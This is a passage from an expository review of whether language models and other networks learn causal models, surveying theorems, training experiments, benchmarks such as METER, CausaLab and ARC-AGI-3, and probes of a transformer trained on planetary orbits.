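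The printed table is a weaker objection for large environments. With a million combinations of interventions, and many mixtures of each, no table of practical size could list every decision. A system that made good decisions in every case would need a compact way to work them out, and a causal model is the obvious candidate. This is plausible, but the theorems don't prove it, because they don't limit the size of the agent. Researchers would still have to look inside a network, as they did with Othello, to find out how it reaches its decisions.

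The theorems also don't show that any form of training will produce such an agent. Training that rewards success across many environments favours causal knowledge, because an agent can't do well in all of them without it. But Richens and Everitt warn that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, however strong the incentive. Their example is a system that learns to predict Y from records of X and Y, and then has to keep predicting well after someone intervenes on either variable. It needs to know which variable affects the other, but it usually can't learn this from the records alone. Examples of X collected after the intervention can help, because if the distribution of X changes when someone intervenes on Y, then Y must affect X.

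Both sides of the dispute over prediction can therefore use the same theorem. Those who expect scale to be enough can say that if training produces a truly robust agent, that agent will have learned causes, whether or not anyone designed it to. Pearl's supporters can reply that a system with only observational data is not guaranteed to become that robust. Which side is right about language models depends on how much their training text reveals about people's interventions.

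## Whether causes can be learned from text without acting

People often describe interventions and their results, as in repair manuals, recipes, accounts of failed attempts and reports of drug trials. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore doesn't settle what a reader of such text can learn, as Pearl conceded in 2023. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the experimental results in a scientific paper are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper.

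Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, still defends the older argument and concludes from it that progress towards general intelligence is limited by theory, not by data or scale. But the argument applies to language models only to the extent that their training text is observational.

Reports of interventions can mislead too, even when each one is true. In world B, where X copies Y, setting X to 1 leaves Y a coin flip. Suppose people try this many times and write up every trial in which Y was 1, but only one in nine of the others. Y is then 1 in 90% of the published reports, the same share we would expect in world A, where Y copies X. A model or a person learning from these reports would get the causes wrong.

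### A fact, a method and a discovery

People who disagree about what language models can learn from text often have different achievements in mind. A model may learn a causal fact from a boiler manual, for example that closing a certain valve stops a leak. It may learn a method from hundreds of repair logs, such as changing one part at a time and checking the result after each change. A third achievement would be a discovery, such as finding the fault in a new boiler that nobody has written about.

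Text can state causes that people already know and give examples of how to find others. A model that has learned the method from text might discover a cause that nobody knows, if it can run experiments or tell somebody else what to try. When Pearl says that language models summarise people's world models, he is denying that they make discoveries. Thomas makes a similar distinction, accepting that AI systems can learn vast amounts of explanatory knowledge in training but reserving the word "intelligence" for creating such knowledge. He also argues that training only adjusts a model's parameters within a fixed set of possible functions.

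### How strongly training favours the right causes

Training corrects a false causal belief only if the belief makes the model's predictions worse. Suppose a model believes that it is in world A, but its text comes from world B. Ordinary records of X and Y don't expose the mistake, but when a passage reports the outcome of do(X=1), the model gives Y=1 a probability of 0.9, and Y is 1 only half the time. Its average cost per report is:

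0.5 × 0.152 + 0.5 × 3.322 = 1.74 bits

A model with the right belief would have a loss of 1 bit per report, so the mistake adds 0.74 bits. If 1% of passages are such reports, the mistake adds an average of 0.007 bits per passage. Training pushes the model towards the right causes, but more weakly when experimental text makes up a smaller share of the data.

The reports are better evidence than this average suggests. If five of ten reports have Y = 1, the ten together are 165 times as likely in world B as in world A, so a careful reader would need only a handful of reports to tell which world they came from. Training doesn't use the reports this efficiently, because many other changes to the model would lower the total loss more.

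The 1% figure is invented, and the share for any single causal fact must be far lower. If that 1% were spread evenly over 10,000 such facts, getting one right would save less than a millionth of a bit per passage. A general skill could save much more. When a passage reports five trials, the first four help to predict the fifth, whatever the trials are about. Learning to use experimental results this way would save a little on every such passage, so a model trained on prediction may learn to interpret experiments before it learns most individual facts.

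### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked whether an agent could learn to do science only by reading about earlier experiments. They argued that it could in principle, because a procedure such as "set each variable in turn and see what changes" is the same no matter which variables cause which. An agent can copy the procedure from recordings and apply it to a system it has never seen, which gives it the information it needs to work out the causes.

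To test this, the researchers built simulated systems of five variables, A to E, and drew new causal links at random for each episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to a high or low value and observed the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. They trained a neural network to predict the expert's actions from recordings, so the network never acted during training.

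In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two move together. The researchers then let the agent act for itself in systems where the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent discovered and used this causal link, which was absent from all its training data. It came close to the best possible reward, and its actions matched the optimal ones more often than simpler strategies did, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value of E or choosing the variable most correlated with E.

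In further tests, agents that could only observe the new systems, without intervening, did much worse, so the training had taught a way of finding causes rather than the causes themselves. The agent also needed varied training examples. The original training systems had 1,277 different causal structures. An agent trained on 428 structures handled new ones less well, and one trained on 195 did poorly.

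The experiment also weakens Thomas's argument about fixed functions, because it shows that a fixed set of functions can include one that learns. Nobody retrained the agent for each new system, yet it could work out an unfamiliar causal structure from the results in its memory.

Explanations mattered most in a harder task. The agent earned a reward for picking the object in a room that had a unique colour, shape or texture, but it wasn't told which of these features counted. It first used a magic wand to change objects and test this. Agents learned the task much more readily when they also had to predict short explanations of the results, such as a statement that shape counted.

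In a related task where agents could not experiment, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. Wrong explanations would presumably have taught the wrong rule just as well, which matters for models that learn from the internet.

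Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the wand task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-token prediction. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always a property such as colour or shape, while the answer in the new game was texture. Chinchilla could find the new answer by experimenting, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. It did noticeably worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer.

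These systems were small, had no feedback loops, and allowed only a few kinds of experiment. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also learn by acting to develop more robust strategies than models that learn only passively. The expert's choices in the recordings also depended only on results that the agent could see, whereas in ordinary text people often act on things they don't mention. An engineer who replaces a pump because of a strange noise may write down only that he replaced it, and a model that copies him learns to replace pumps without checking for the noise.

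### When records and experiments disagree

If the pressure to learn causes grows with the share of experimental text, adding more such text should help. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested this by training small transformers on artificial worlds. In the test worlds, a hidden common cause made Y tend to fall as X rose, although setting X higher raised Y. Each problem gave the model four records from a world and asked what Y would be if somebody set X to a certain value.

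Xun first raised the share of interventional examples in training from zero to 100% while keeping the records in the prompt observational, but the model did not steadily improve. With no interventional examples, it got the direction of the effect right in 50% of cases, the rate expected by chance, and with them it did so in 20% to 40%. The model predicted larger effects as the share rose, but it took their direction from the misleading records in the prompt.

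The kind of evidence in the prompt mattered much more. Xun trained a separate model for each kind and tested all of them on the same 50 worlds.

| Evidence in the prompt | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational records | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Results of interventions | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The model in the middle row had learned more than its score suggests. It could use the results of interventions, but when its prompts also included observational records, it tended to follow the records instead. When Xun deleted them, it got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. Following the records was reasonable, because most pairs of variables in the training worlds had no hidden common cause, so the correlation gave the right answer.

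The score of 41 needs some caution, because setting X higher raised Y in all 50 worlds and throughout training. A model could do well by always predicting a rise, and in tests on other problems Xun's models did tend to predict one. Xun then retrained them on worlds with effects in both directions. The model trained only on interventions still predicted the correct direction in worlds like those in its training data, but the predictions of the model trained on both kinds of evidence barely changed with X.

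This is a preprint by a single author about very small models, so its percentages are weak evidence about commercial systems. But it does show that the calculation in bits leaves out the effect of shortcuts. If a shortcut already gives the right answer most of the time, a stronger push towards causal knowledge may not be enough.

### A theorem about fine-tuning

In a May 2026 preprint, *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo claim to have found a more basic obstacle. They consider problems in which a model is told which variables correlate and which are independent, and must decide whether a causal claim follows. They argue that fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences and putting examples in the prompt all fail when two causal diagrams produce nearly the same data, and that more data or larger models wouldn't help.

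Their theorem treats a model as scoring each possible answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. If two answers to the same problem have nearly the same features, their scores can't differ by much:

difference in score ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

Here B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how far apart the features of the two answers are. If Bκ is 10, the scores can differ by up to 2 when δ is 0.02, but only by up to 0.2 when δ is 0.0002. A problem with 24 variables takes over 1,100 tokens to describe, and right and wrong reasoning may differ by only a few tokens. Roy and Parbhoo estimate that δ is inversely proportional to the square of the number of variables, so doubling the number of variables halves the largest possible difference in score.

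The inequality is correct, but it isn't specific to causation. It would apply equally to two readings of a long contract that differ by a single "not". It also assumes that training barely changes the model's features (lazy training). Real networks can learn new features, and the theorem doesn't cover pretraining, in which a language model acquires most of its features. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that a network that learned new features might escape the limit. They also cite a fine-tuned model that scored 98.2% on problems with up to six variables, so fine-tuning can work well on small problems. The theorem therefore doesn't support their claim that the failure is fundamental.

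One of their main examples is also wrong. They say the independences in the data can distinguish a chain, in which V₁ affects V₂ and V₂ affects V₃, from a fork, in which V₂ affects both V₁ and V₃. In both cases, V₁ and V₃ are correlated until we hold V₂ fixed, and then they are independent, so no method could choose between the two from that information, however it was trained.

The proposed remedy leaves the choice between diagrams to a separate program. A language model first suggests several candidates. The program then prompts the model with simple questions, such as whether V₃ would change if somebody set V₁, and raises the probability of the candidates that agree with each answer. Splitting the hard question into easier ones in this way raised the score of a model called GLM-5.1 from 34 to 93 out of 100 on the original small problems.

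Roy and Parbhoo call these questions interventional, but the same language model answers them using only the list of correlations, without anyone intervening on anything. Their proof assumes that the model answers such questions correctly more than half the time. That assumption is in doubt when the correlations fit both answers, as they do for worlds A and B.

The results on larger problems are weak evidence as well. The method got more than 80% right on problems with 7 to 24 variables, compared with 52% for a fine-tuned model. But as Roy and Parbhoo describe the test, the correct answer to every problem was no, so a program that always answered no would have scored 100%.

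### What changes when a model can act

A language model makes a real intervention when it changes a line of code and reruns the tests, because it sets a variable and observes what actually happens. Tools let models do this during use, and reinforcement learning makes it part of training.

Learning from the results of its own actions lets a model avoid two weaknesses of written reports. The model's choice of action depends only on its input and chance, so once we account for the input, no hidden factor can have influenced both the action and the result. Training also includes failures as well as successes, so the results aren't selectively reported.

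A model can intervene only in the environments its developers provide. Fixing software teaches it what changes to code do, but nothing directly about what a drug does to the liver. In a simulator, it learns the effects the programmers built in. Training also rewards success rather than understanding, so it rewards a trick that works in every training environment as much as knowledge of the causes. How well the model does in unfamiliar settings depends on whether it learns to experiment well in general.

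Training can improve experiments in a familiar system. There are usually too many possible experiments to run them all. Testing every pair of 100 compounds, for example, takes 4,950 experiments. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to choose which variable to set in a simulated system, and to what value. At each step the model proposed four interventions, and training made it more likely to propose the most informative one and less likely to propose the least informative. With 30 variables, the final estimates of how the variables affect one another had about a third of the error of those from simpler strategies.

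The model started with the causal diagram and had to learn only the exact form of each effect. The method also fine-tunes the model for the system it is studying, so the result is better evidence that the model can learn one system with practice than that it can handle new ones. The method ran all four proposals in the simulation to find the best one, which would be expensive in a laboratory.

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) addresses the question of new settings more directly. It describes an agent that seeks out informative interventions in a world whose causal rules change with a hidden state. When there were two hidden states, the agent learned a separate causal pattern for each. But the agent's designers built in the search for causes, so the result doesn't show that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce the same behaviour.

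Two studies from 2026 gave existing language models unfamiliar systems to investigate. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), people and models had to find out which two of four objects switched on a machine, and whether it needed both or only one. Adults who chose their own tests did better than adults who watched somebody else's. When the machine needed both objects, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified them, compared with 45% of those who watched.

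The language models varied widely on the same task. GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 games, a higher rate than people (34 of 51), while o4-mini did so in 6 of 24. When GPT-5 succeeded, it needed about 10 tests, compared with 8.5 for the six best people. Samiei and colleagues conclude that language models don't consistently benefit from choosing their own tests. DeepSeek's reasoning model solved 8 of these games and its chat model only 1. The difference may come from more reinforcement learning, more thinking before each test, or both. The models may also have been trained on text about puzzles of this type, which psychologists have used since 2000.

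*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made recall much less useful by using a new causal system in every game. The model saw earlier measurements of some crystals and could adjust the properties of one crystal. It then had to predict the frequency of another and state which properties affected which. With six variables and only the earlier measurements, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of games, but its causal diagrams scored 0.47 out of 1. When it could also experiment, its diagrams improved to 0.80, but it predicted the frequency correctly in only 80% of games.

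Association was enough for the high prediction score, because the second crystal's other properties were visible and nobody intervened on it. The better diagrams show that GPT-5.2 could learn causes by experimenting in a system that no text describes. That is a small discovery of the kind Pearl doubts, though in a much simpler setting than his example of smoking and cancer.

Giving a model the results of good experiments didn't replace letting it choose its own. When Yang and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-5-mini a set of ideal interventions with their results, its predictions in four-variable games rose to 90% correct, but its causal diagrams got worse. The models also stopped too early, typically leaving about half of their permitted experiments unused, and in failed games they often settled on an explanation that contradicted their own results. An instruction to check the explanation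 against the data raised the share of correct predictions in four-variable games from 48% to 60%, so some of the failures came from how the models used their results, not from a lack of experiments.

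## How current models perform on tests of causal reasoning

In the crystal game, GPT-5.2 could predict frequencies well without the right causal diagram, because association was enough. Every test of causal reasoning has this problem to some degree, so a right answer is good evidence of causal understanding only if the model had no easier way to reach it.

### What a test has to rule out

The most obvious shortcut on a test of causal reasoning is to recall the answer. Testers can prevent this by asking about made-up things, like the Quabs in Zečević and colleagues' questions to GPT-4, or about real events that have no well-known connection.

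The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. Writers mark causes with phrases like "because" and "led to", so a model can often find the cause in a passage by finding the phrase. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of the field, suggests that this habit of writers may explain why GPT models tend to see causal links between events that have none. People rarely write that two events are unrelated. According to the survey, multiple-choice options can also offer shortcuts to the answer. If most of the correct answers on a test are "no", a model that always says no will score well.

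Leaked answers are harder to control for. Once a test is on the internet, later models may train on it. Keeping the questions private prevents this, and rewording public questions helps detect it.

### Familiar causes and bare correlations

The results from 2023 seemed to contradict each other. Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT models scored high on familiar cause-and-effect pairs, where the models could have recalled the answers. The models also beat earlier methods on counterfactual questions, though Zhao and colleagues point out that these questions were simple. Each gave a single premise and asked what would have happened without it.

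Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, removed the familiar content. A short problem in the style of their test looks like this:

- A, B and C form a closed system with no hidden variables.
- A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A is independent of B.
- Does it follow that A directly causes C?

If A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, then both affect C, because A and B would correlate if C affected either of them. If A and B instead correlated until we held C fixed, we couldn't draw that conclusion, because the pattern would fit both a chain, where one affects C and C affects the other, and a fork, where C affects both.

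The test had 1,162 problems with up to six variables, and the causal claim was valid in about 15% of them. GPT-4 accepted about half of the valid claims, but only 21% of the claims it accepted were valid. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 29 out of 100, compared with 20 for coin flips. It judged 65% of the problems correctly, while rejecting every claim would have been correct for 85%.

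Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned models on more than 200,000 such problems. The best model reached an F1 of 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the causal claims, and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables from A, B and C to Z, Y and X. Renaming the variables lowered another model's score from 94.3 to 32.0. Neither change altered the logic of the problems, so these models had mostly learned what the problems looked like.

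Newer models do better, though not always. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) finds that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini outperform conventional models on the same problems from this test. But GLM-5.1, a 2026 model, did badly in Roy and Parbhoo's experiments until a separate program split each problem into simple questions for it to answer. A large part of its difficulty was therefore in organising a long deduction.

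Progress has been clearer on CounterBench, a 2025 test of counterfactual questions about systems with stated rules. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language models in the original study did little better than chance. A year and a half later, six newer models got between 77% and 86% of the questions right in *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). Some of the increase could come from the newer models having seen the questions in training, since the test had been public for over a year by then.

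### Three questions about one passage

Scores at different levels of the ladder are hard to compare when each level has its own test, because one test may use harder texts. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking three questions about every passage. In the paper's example, a clot in a 58-year-old man's coronary artery has cut off blood to part of his heart. The passage explains that a procedure called PCI reopens blocked arteries, and that heart muscle died progressively during the four hours the clot went untreated.

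| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | What caused the lack of blood to the heart? | The clot |
| Intervention | What is the expected outcome if doctors perform PCI? | Blood flow returns |
| Counterfactual | Would less muscle have died if the initial screening had found the clot? | Yes |

One wrong answer to the second question is that PCI will restore blood flow and reduce mortality by 50%. The passage contains no information about mortality.

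METER contains 4,145 passages, mostly from news and Wikipedia, and each question has five options. To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers showed pairs of events to three advanced models without the passages and kept a pair only if all three answered that neither event inherently causes the other. The table shows how often some of the models tested, and a group of five students, chose the right option. The prompts included no worked examples, and random guessing would score 20%.

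| | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 64.5% | 31.3% | 25.9% |

The best models nearly matched students at finding a cause but scored 18 points lower on counterfactuals. Worked examples narrowed the gap a little, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score to 77.5%. The students answered only 100 items, so their scores are approximate, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

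Going from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters added about 18 points each to scores on intervention and counterfactuals, but almost nothing to scores on discovery. Two versions of a model called Qwen3-Next showed a similar pattern. The version trained to reason at length before answering scored 0.8 points higher than the other on discovery, 2.4 on intervention and 6.1 on counterfactuals. Longer reasoning therefore helped most on the questions where matching words in the question to words in the passage works worst, which would be surprising if the models were only matching words.

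The levels in METER differ slightly from Pearl's. Its discovery questions require an AI to identify a cause that the passage states or implies, which takes careful reading and has little to do with inferring causes from data. Zhao and colleagues note that "intervention" in tests like this means introducing an action into a story, not changing the process that generates the data. The test measures whether an AI can use a causal model that the passage supplies.

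The wrong answers show more about how models fail than the scores do. Each wrong option contradicted the passage, added something the passage didn't support, reversed cause and effect, or stated a true but irrelevant fact. If these four kinds were equally common, a model choosing wrong options at random would reverse cause and effect in a quarter of its errors. On counterfactual questions, Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 7% of its errors, while half of its errors added something the passage didn't support. On discovery questions, its most common mistake was choosing an irrelevant fact.

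The models usually erred by going beyond the text or ignoring part of it, and seldom lost track of which event was the cause. When Li and colleagues repeated the relevant sentences separately in the prompt, scores rose by 3 points on discovery, 2.5 on intervention and 4.6 on counterfactuals, which suggests that some errors came from not using the passage properly.

This weakens METER as evidence that models can't reason about causes. A model that adds a plausible medical fact has broken the rules of the test, but it may still correctly predict what PCI does. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote the questions and most of the answers for the two higher levels, although people edited and checked them. The researchers also chose events whose connection the models did not predict, so prior knowledge often hindered the models, whereas it usually helps with ordinary questions about medicine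 or engineering.

### Whether an answer holds together

Multiple-choice questions can't test whether a model can explain its prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore collected 220 open questions about science, history and society, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Such questions have many reasonable answers, so the researchers scored the explanation in two ways.

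For the process score, another AI model, GPT-5.4, broke each answer into claims and listed the causal links between them. It then checked whether the answer's text clearly supported each link. For the second score, it rated the answer against a list of requirements written for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two.

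On the open questions, GPT-5.5 came first of the six models with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and GLM-5.1 came last with 52.0. The same models got 90% to 93% right on an older test of counterfactual questions with short factual answers. Their most common failing on the open questions was to claim a consequence without giving the steps that would lead to it. This happened in 49% of GPT-5.5's answers that scored below 60 and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. GPT-5.5 was also much less likely than the others to stop following the question's premise partway through an answer, for example by including smartphones in a world that wasn't supposed to have them.

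Wang and colleagues give no scores for answers written by people, so it is unclear whether 64.6 is a poor score. The process score also doesn't measure whether the links are true, so an answer that carefully explained how the barometer's needle causes the storm could score well.

The process score seems to depend heavily on how an answer is written. In a further experiment, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to reason through the causes explicitly. Its process score rose from 57 to 68 on history and society but fell from 73 to 64 on science and technology, though the request can't have changed what the model knew about either subject. The final scores are steadier, and a different AI judge ranked the six models in the same order, so the test is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring their causal understanding.

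Lin and colleagues tried to test reasoning without needing to know the correct answer. In their test, called double counterfactual consistency, the model answers a question, changes something in it and answers the new version, then undoes the change and answers again. The first and third answers should agree. For example, if a shop with 12 apples sells 5, 7 are left. If it had sold 8, 4 would be left. Changing the number sold back to 5 should give 7 again.

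Researchers tested six models on a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and most were correct more often than they were consistent. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had memorised solutions. On problems about short computer programs, the models were generally consistent more often than they were correct.

A model could pass this test every time by ignoring both changes and repeating its first answer, which it can see in the standard version when it writes the third. Lin and colleagues saw this danger when they used consistency as a reward in training, and they stopped the training early to limit it. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to causal reasoning. A small Llama model concluded that 55 was at least as large as 63, then repeated the change when it was supposed to undo it.

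Consistency may be more useful as a filter than as a measure. The researchers had the models retry until their first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This made most models more accurate on mathematics problems with an added condition. On altered programming problems, it helped the Llama models but made others worse. All six were small open models with at most about 14 billion parameters, so the results give little idea of how the strongest systems would do.

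### Knowing what usually happens

All of these tests supply the facts or let the model choose them. A model giving advice about real patients or customers also needs accurate estimates of how common things are. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten large datasets about the US population, covering subjects such as health, income, drug use and crime. One question is how likely a 16-year-old is to have ever used marijuana.

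A model scores 100 if its figures are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's, and 0 if they are no better than a crude guess, such as 50% for every group or, on the harder yes/no questions, a flat yes (100%) or no (0%). For example, if the true rate in every group were 20%, estimates of 30% would score 50 on those harder questions, and estimates of 40% would score 0.

When researchers asked yes-or-no questions and used the probabilities of the two answers, the best models averaged 22 on simple questions and 17 on questions that combined several characteristics, such as age, sex and income. When they asked for the probability directly, the best averages were 41 and 33. The yes-or-no averages are lower partly because the format is odd. Someone asked whether a 16-year-old has used marijuana might sensibly answer no every time without believing that the rate is zero.

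The direct questions are fairer, but the models still did badly. On 63 harder tasks, giving the national average for every group would score 46, and no model did much better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were the strongest models tested. Giving GPT-4.1 web access made no difference on 11 tasks where it had scored 0.

Plečko and colleagues draw a causal conclusion from this. Even a correct causal diagram isn't enough to calculate the effect of an intervention if the frequencies are wrong. The barometer shows how. With low pressure on 20% of days, setting the needle by hand leaves an 18% chance of a storm. A model that had the diagram right but thought pressure was low on half of all days would calculate:

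0.7 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.375

A model could misjudge the chance of a storm by a factor of two and still know that pushing a barometer's needle won't change the weather, which is enough to decide whether to push it. Many practical questions also depend more on whether an action works than on exact probabilities. A mechanic can know that closing a valve stops a leak without knowing how many boilers leak. Models can also learn the size of an effect directly from reports of experiments, without calculating it from a diagram and a table of frequencies. Low scores on such calculations are therefore stronger evidence that a model's numerical estimates are unreliable than that it lacks causal knowledge.

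A model also doesn't need to remember frequencies if someone gives it the data. *CausalDS* (2026) tests AI agents, including some of the newest models, on causal problems in data science. In one of its rankings, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1%, compared with 78.7% for Gemini and 72.8% for GLM. GPT-6 and GLM made errors of almost the same typical size, so GPT-6 led mainly because it passed more reliably. The order isn't settled, since in another ranking GLM 5.3 came first and OpenAI's Astra fourth.

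### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

None of these tests shows whether a model can find out how something works by acting on it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes much closer. Each game is an abstract, turn-based puzzle without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores very low.

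For example, a player in a hypothetical game might press a key and see a red block move. When the block touches a gate, the gate opens, but a blue block has no effect. The player might conclude that red opens gates. If every red block so far has been square and every blue one round, though, the shape could be the cause, and the player would need to test a round red block or a square blue one to find out. A player with few moves left has to decide whether that test is worth a move.

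The game is a good test of causal reasoning in the ways that matter most. No text explains the rules, the game contains few words that could reveal them, and the foundation bases its official scores on unpublished games. The player also learns from its own interventions.

Scores rose quickly. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time of release, scored 0.50%. In July the foundation measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back.

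On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing context (what the model keeps in view during a long game). The foundation treats the 62.7% from the standard harness as the figure to compare with other models. Astra probably scored lower with the standard harness mainly because it lost track of what it had already found out. Its parameters were the same in both tests, so an inability to learn the rules can't explain most of the 37-point difference.

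That also makes the March scores harder to interpret. Some of the earlier failures may have come from poor handling of long games, and nobody can tell how many without rerunning the older models with a better harness.

Astra's result is strong evidence that a model can learn what its own actions do in a new environment. This is intervention knowledge, and it is hard to explain as recall. The result is consistent with a smaller one from the crystal game, where GPT-5.2's causal diagrams improved once it could experiment.

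A high score on these games is weaker evidence of a full causal model. Winning may require only knowledge of which state follows each action, as in the 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues, and the score doesn't depend on predicting what would happen if one of the rules were changed. If every red block in the game is square, a player with the wrong theory about whether colour or shape matters can win just as easily. The games are also far tidier than a hospital or a company, where results arrive late, causes stay hidden and experiments can do damage. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar games. The models would still have learned something real, but the skill could be narrower than the score suggests.

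### Two readings of the mixed scores

Several results fit the view that models only match patterns. Fine-tuned models lost up to two thirds of their score when A, B and C were renamed Z, Y and X. On METER, scores dropped from 93% to about 73%, which may be because the text often contains the cause but not the outcome of an imaginary change. Models also gave fluent answers to open questions but left steps out of the causal chain. Under the causal-parrots argument, we would expect roughly this mixture of success on familiar material and failure elsewhere.

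On the other reading, the models have a real but uneven ability to reason about causes. They do better with short causal stories than long ones, and better when they have time to reason. Many of their failures have other explanations, such as adding facts from outside the passage or losing track of a long game. The renaming results come from much weaker models trained heavily on a single type of problem, so they are weak evidence of how a model handles a problem it hasn't seen before.

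For the strongest models of 2026, the second reading fits the evidence better. Astra did very well on games it had never seen, where a pure pattern matcher should do worst. Pattern matching also doesn't clearly explain why these models so rarely reversed cause and effect on METER, after the researchers had removed the pairs of events that models already associated. It does explain a good deal about older and smaller models. Xun's small transformers could use experimental results but still followed misleading correlations in the prompt, which shows that the same network can do both.

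This judgement depends heavily on one set of games, because most of the causal tests haven't been run on the latest models. The strongest systems in the METER results, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, as do GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which Plečko and colleagues used. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are newer, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The low scores apply only to the systems and prompts tested, and the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores within six months is a reason not to assume that current models would score as low.

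A fairer way to compare the two readings would be to give the newest models the same causal problems several times, changing the names, wording and story each time but keeping the underlying structure. A model that had learned the structure would score about the same on every version. Jin and colleagues did this with their fine-tuned models in 2023, and repeating it with a model like Astra would require only their published test and newly reworded versions of its problems.

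Even a high average score on a test of causal reasoning wouldn't show which questions a model gets wrong, and safety depends partly on that. A model that is right about 95% of interventions may be wrong about the same 5% every time, and those could be harmless puzzles or the cases in which a mistake would matter most.

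## Whether scale or algorithms decide if causal models are learned

We can't tell from the scores of finished models whether scale or algorithms made the difference, because successive models usually differ in size, data and training method all at once. Small experiments can change one thing at a time. Two of the most useful concern planetary orbits, where we already know the law that a network should find.

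In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Unlike an ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions, Newton's law can be used to predict the effects of interventions, such as where the planet would go if something knocked it off course.

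### A network that predicted orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits, as Kepler's laws do, would also learn Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer on the resulting 20 billion tokens. It had 109 million parameters, roughly the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. It predicted the next position in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

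The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. A very simple method did well with the same 1% when it was given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the network's poor predictions weren't due to having too few examples.

They also fine-tuned the network on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five didn't contain the distance from the sun. When the researchers applied the same search to a model that had the true state, the search found Newton's law every time.

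Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state of a solar system. Vafa and colleagues therefore built a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. It examines what a network does with a small amount of new information, in these steps:

1. Choose the state that the network should have learned. For orbits, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
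2. Invent 100 small tasks with 100 examples each. In each task, the correct output is a different weighted sum of the parts of the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. Have all 100 copies predict the outputs for the same new inputs.
5. Compare the inputs in pairs. If the network works from the state, the copies should give similar answers for two inputs with similar states and different answers for two inputs with different states.
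6. Do the same with a simple model that receives the true state directly, and compare the results.

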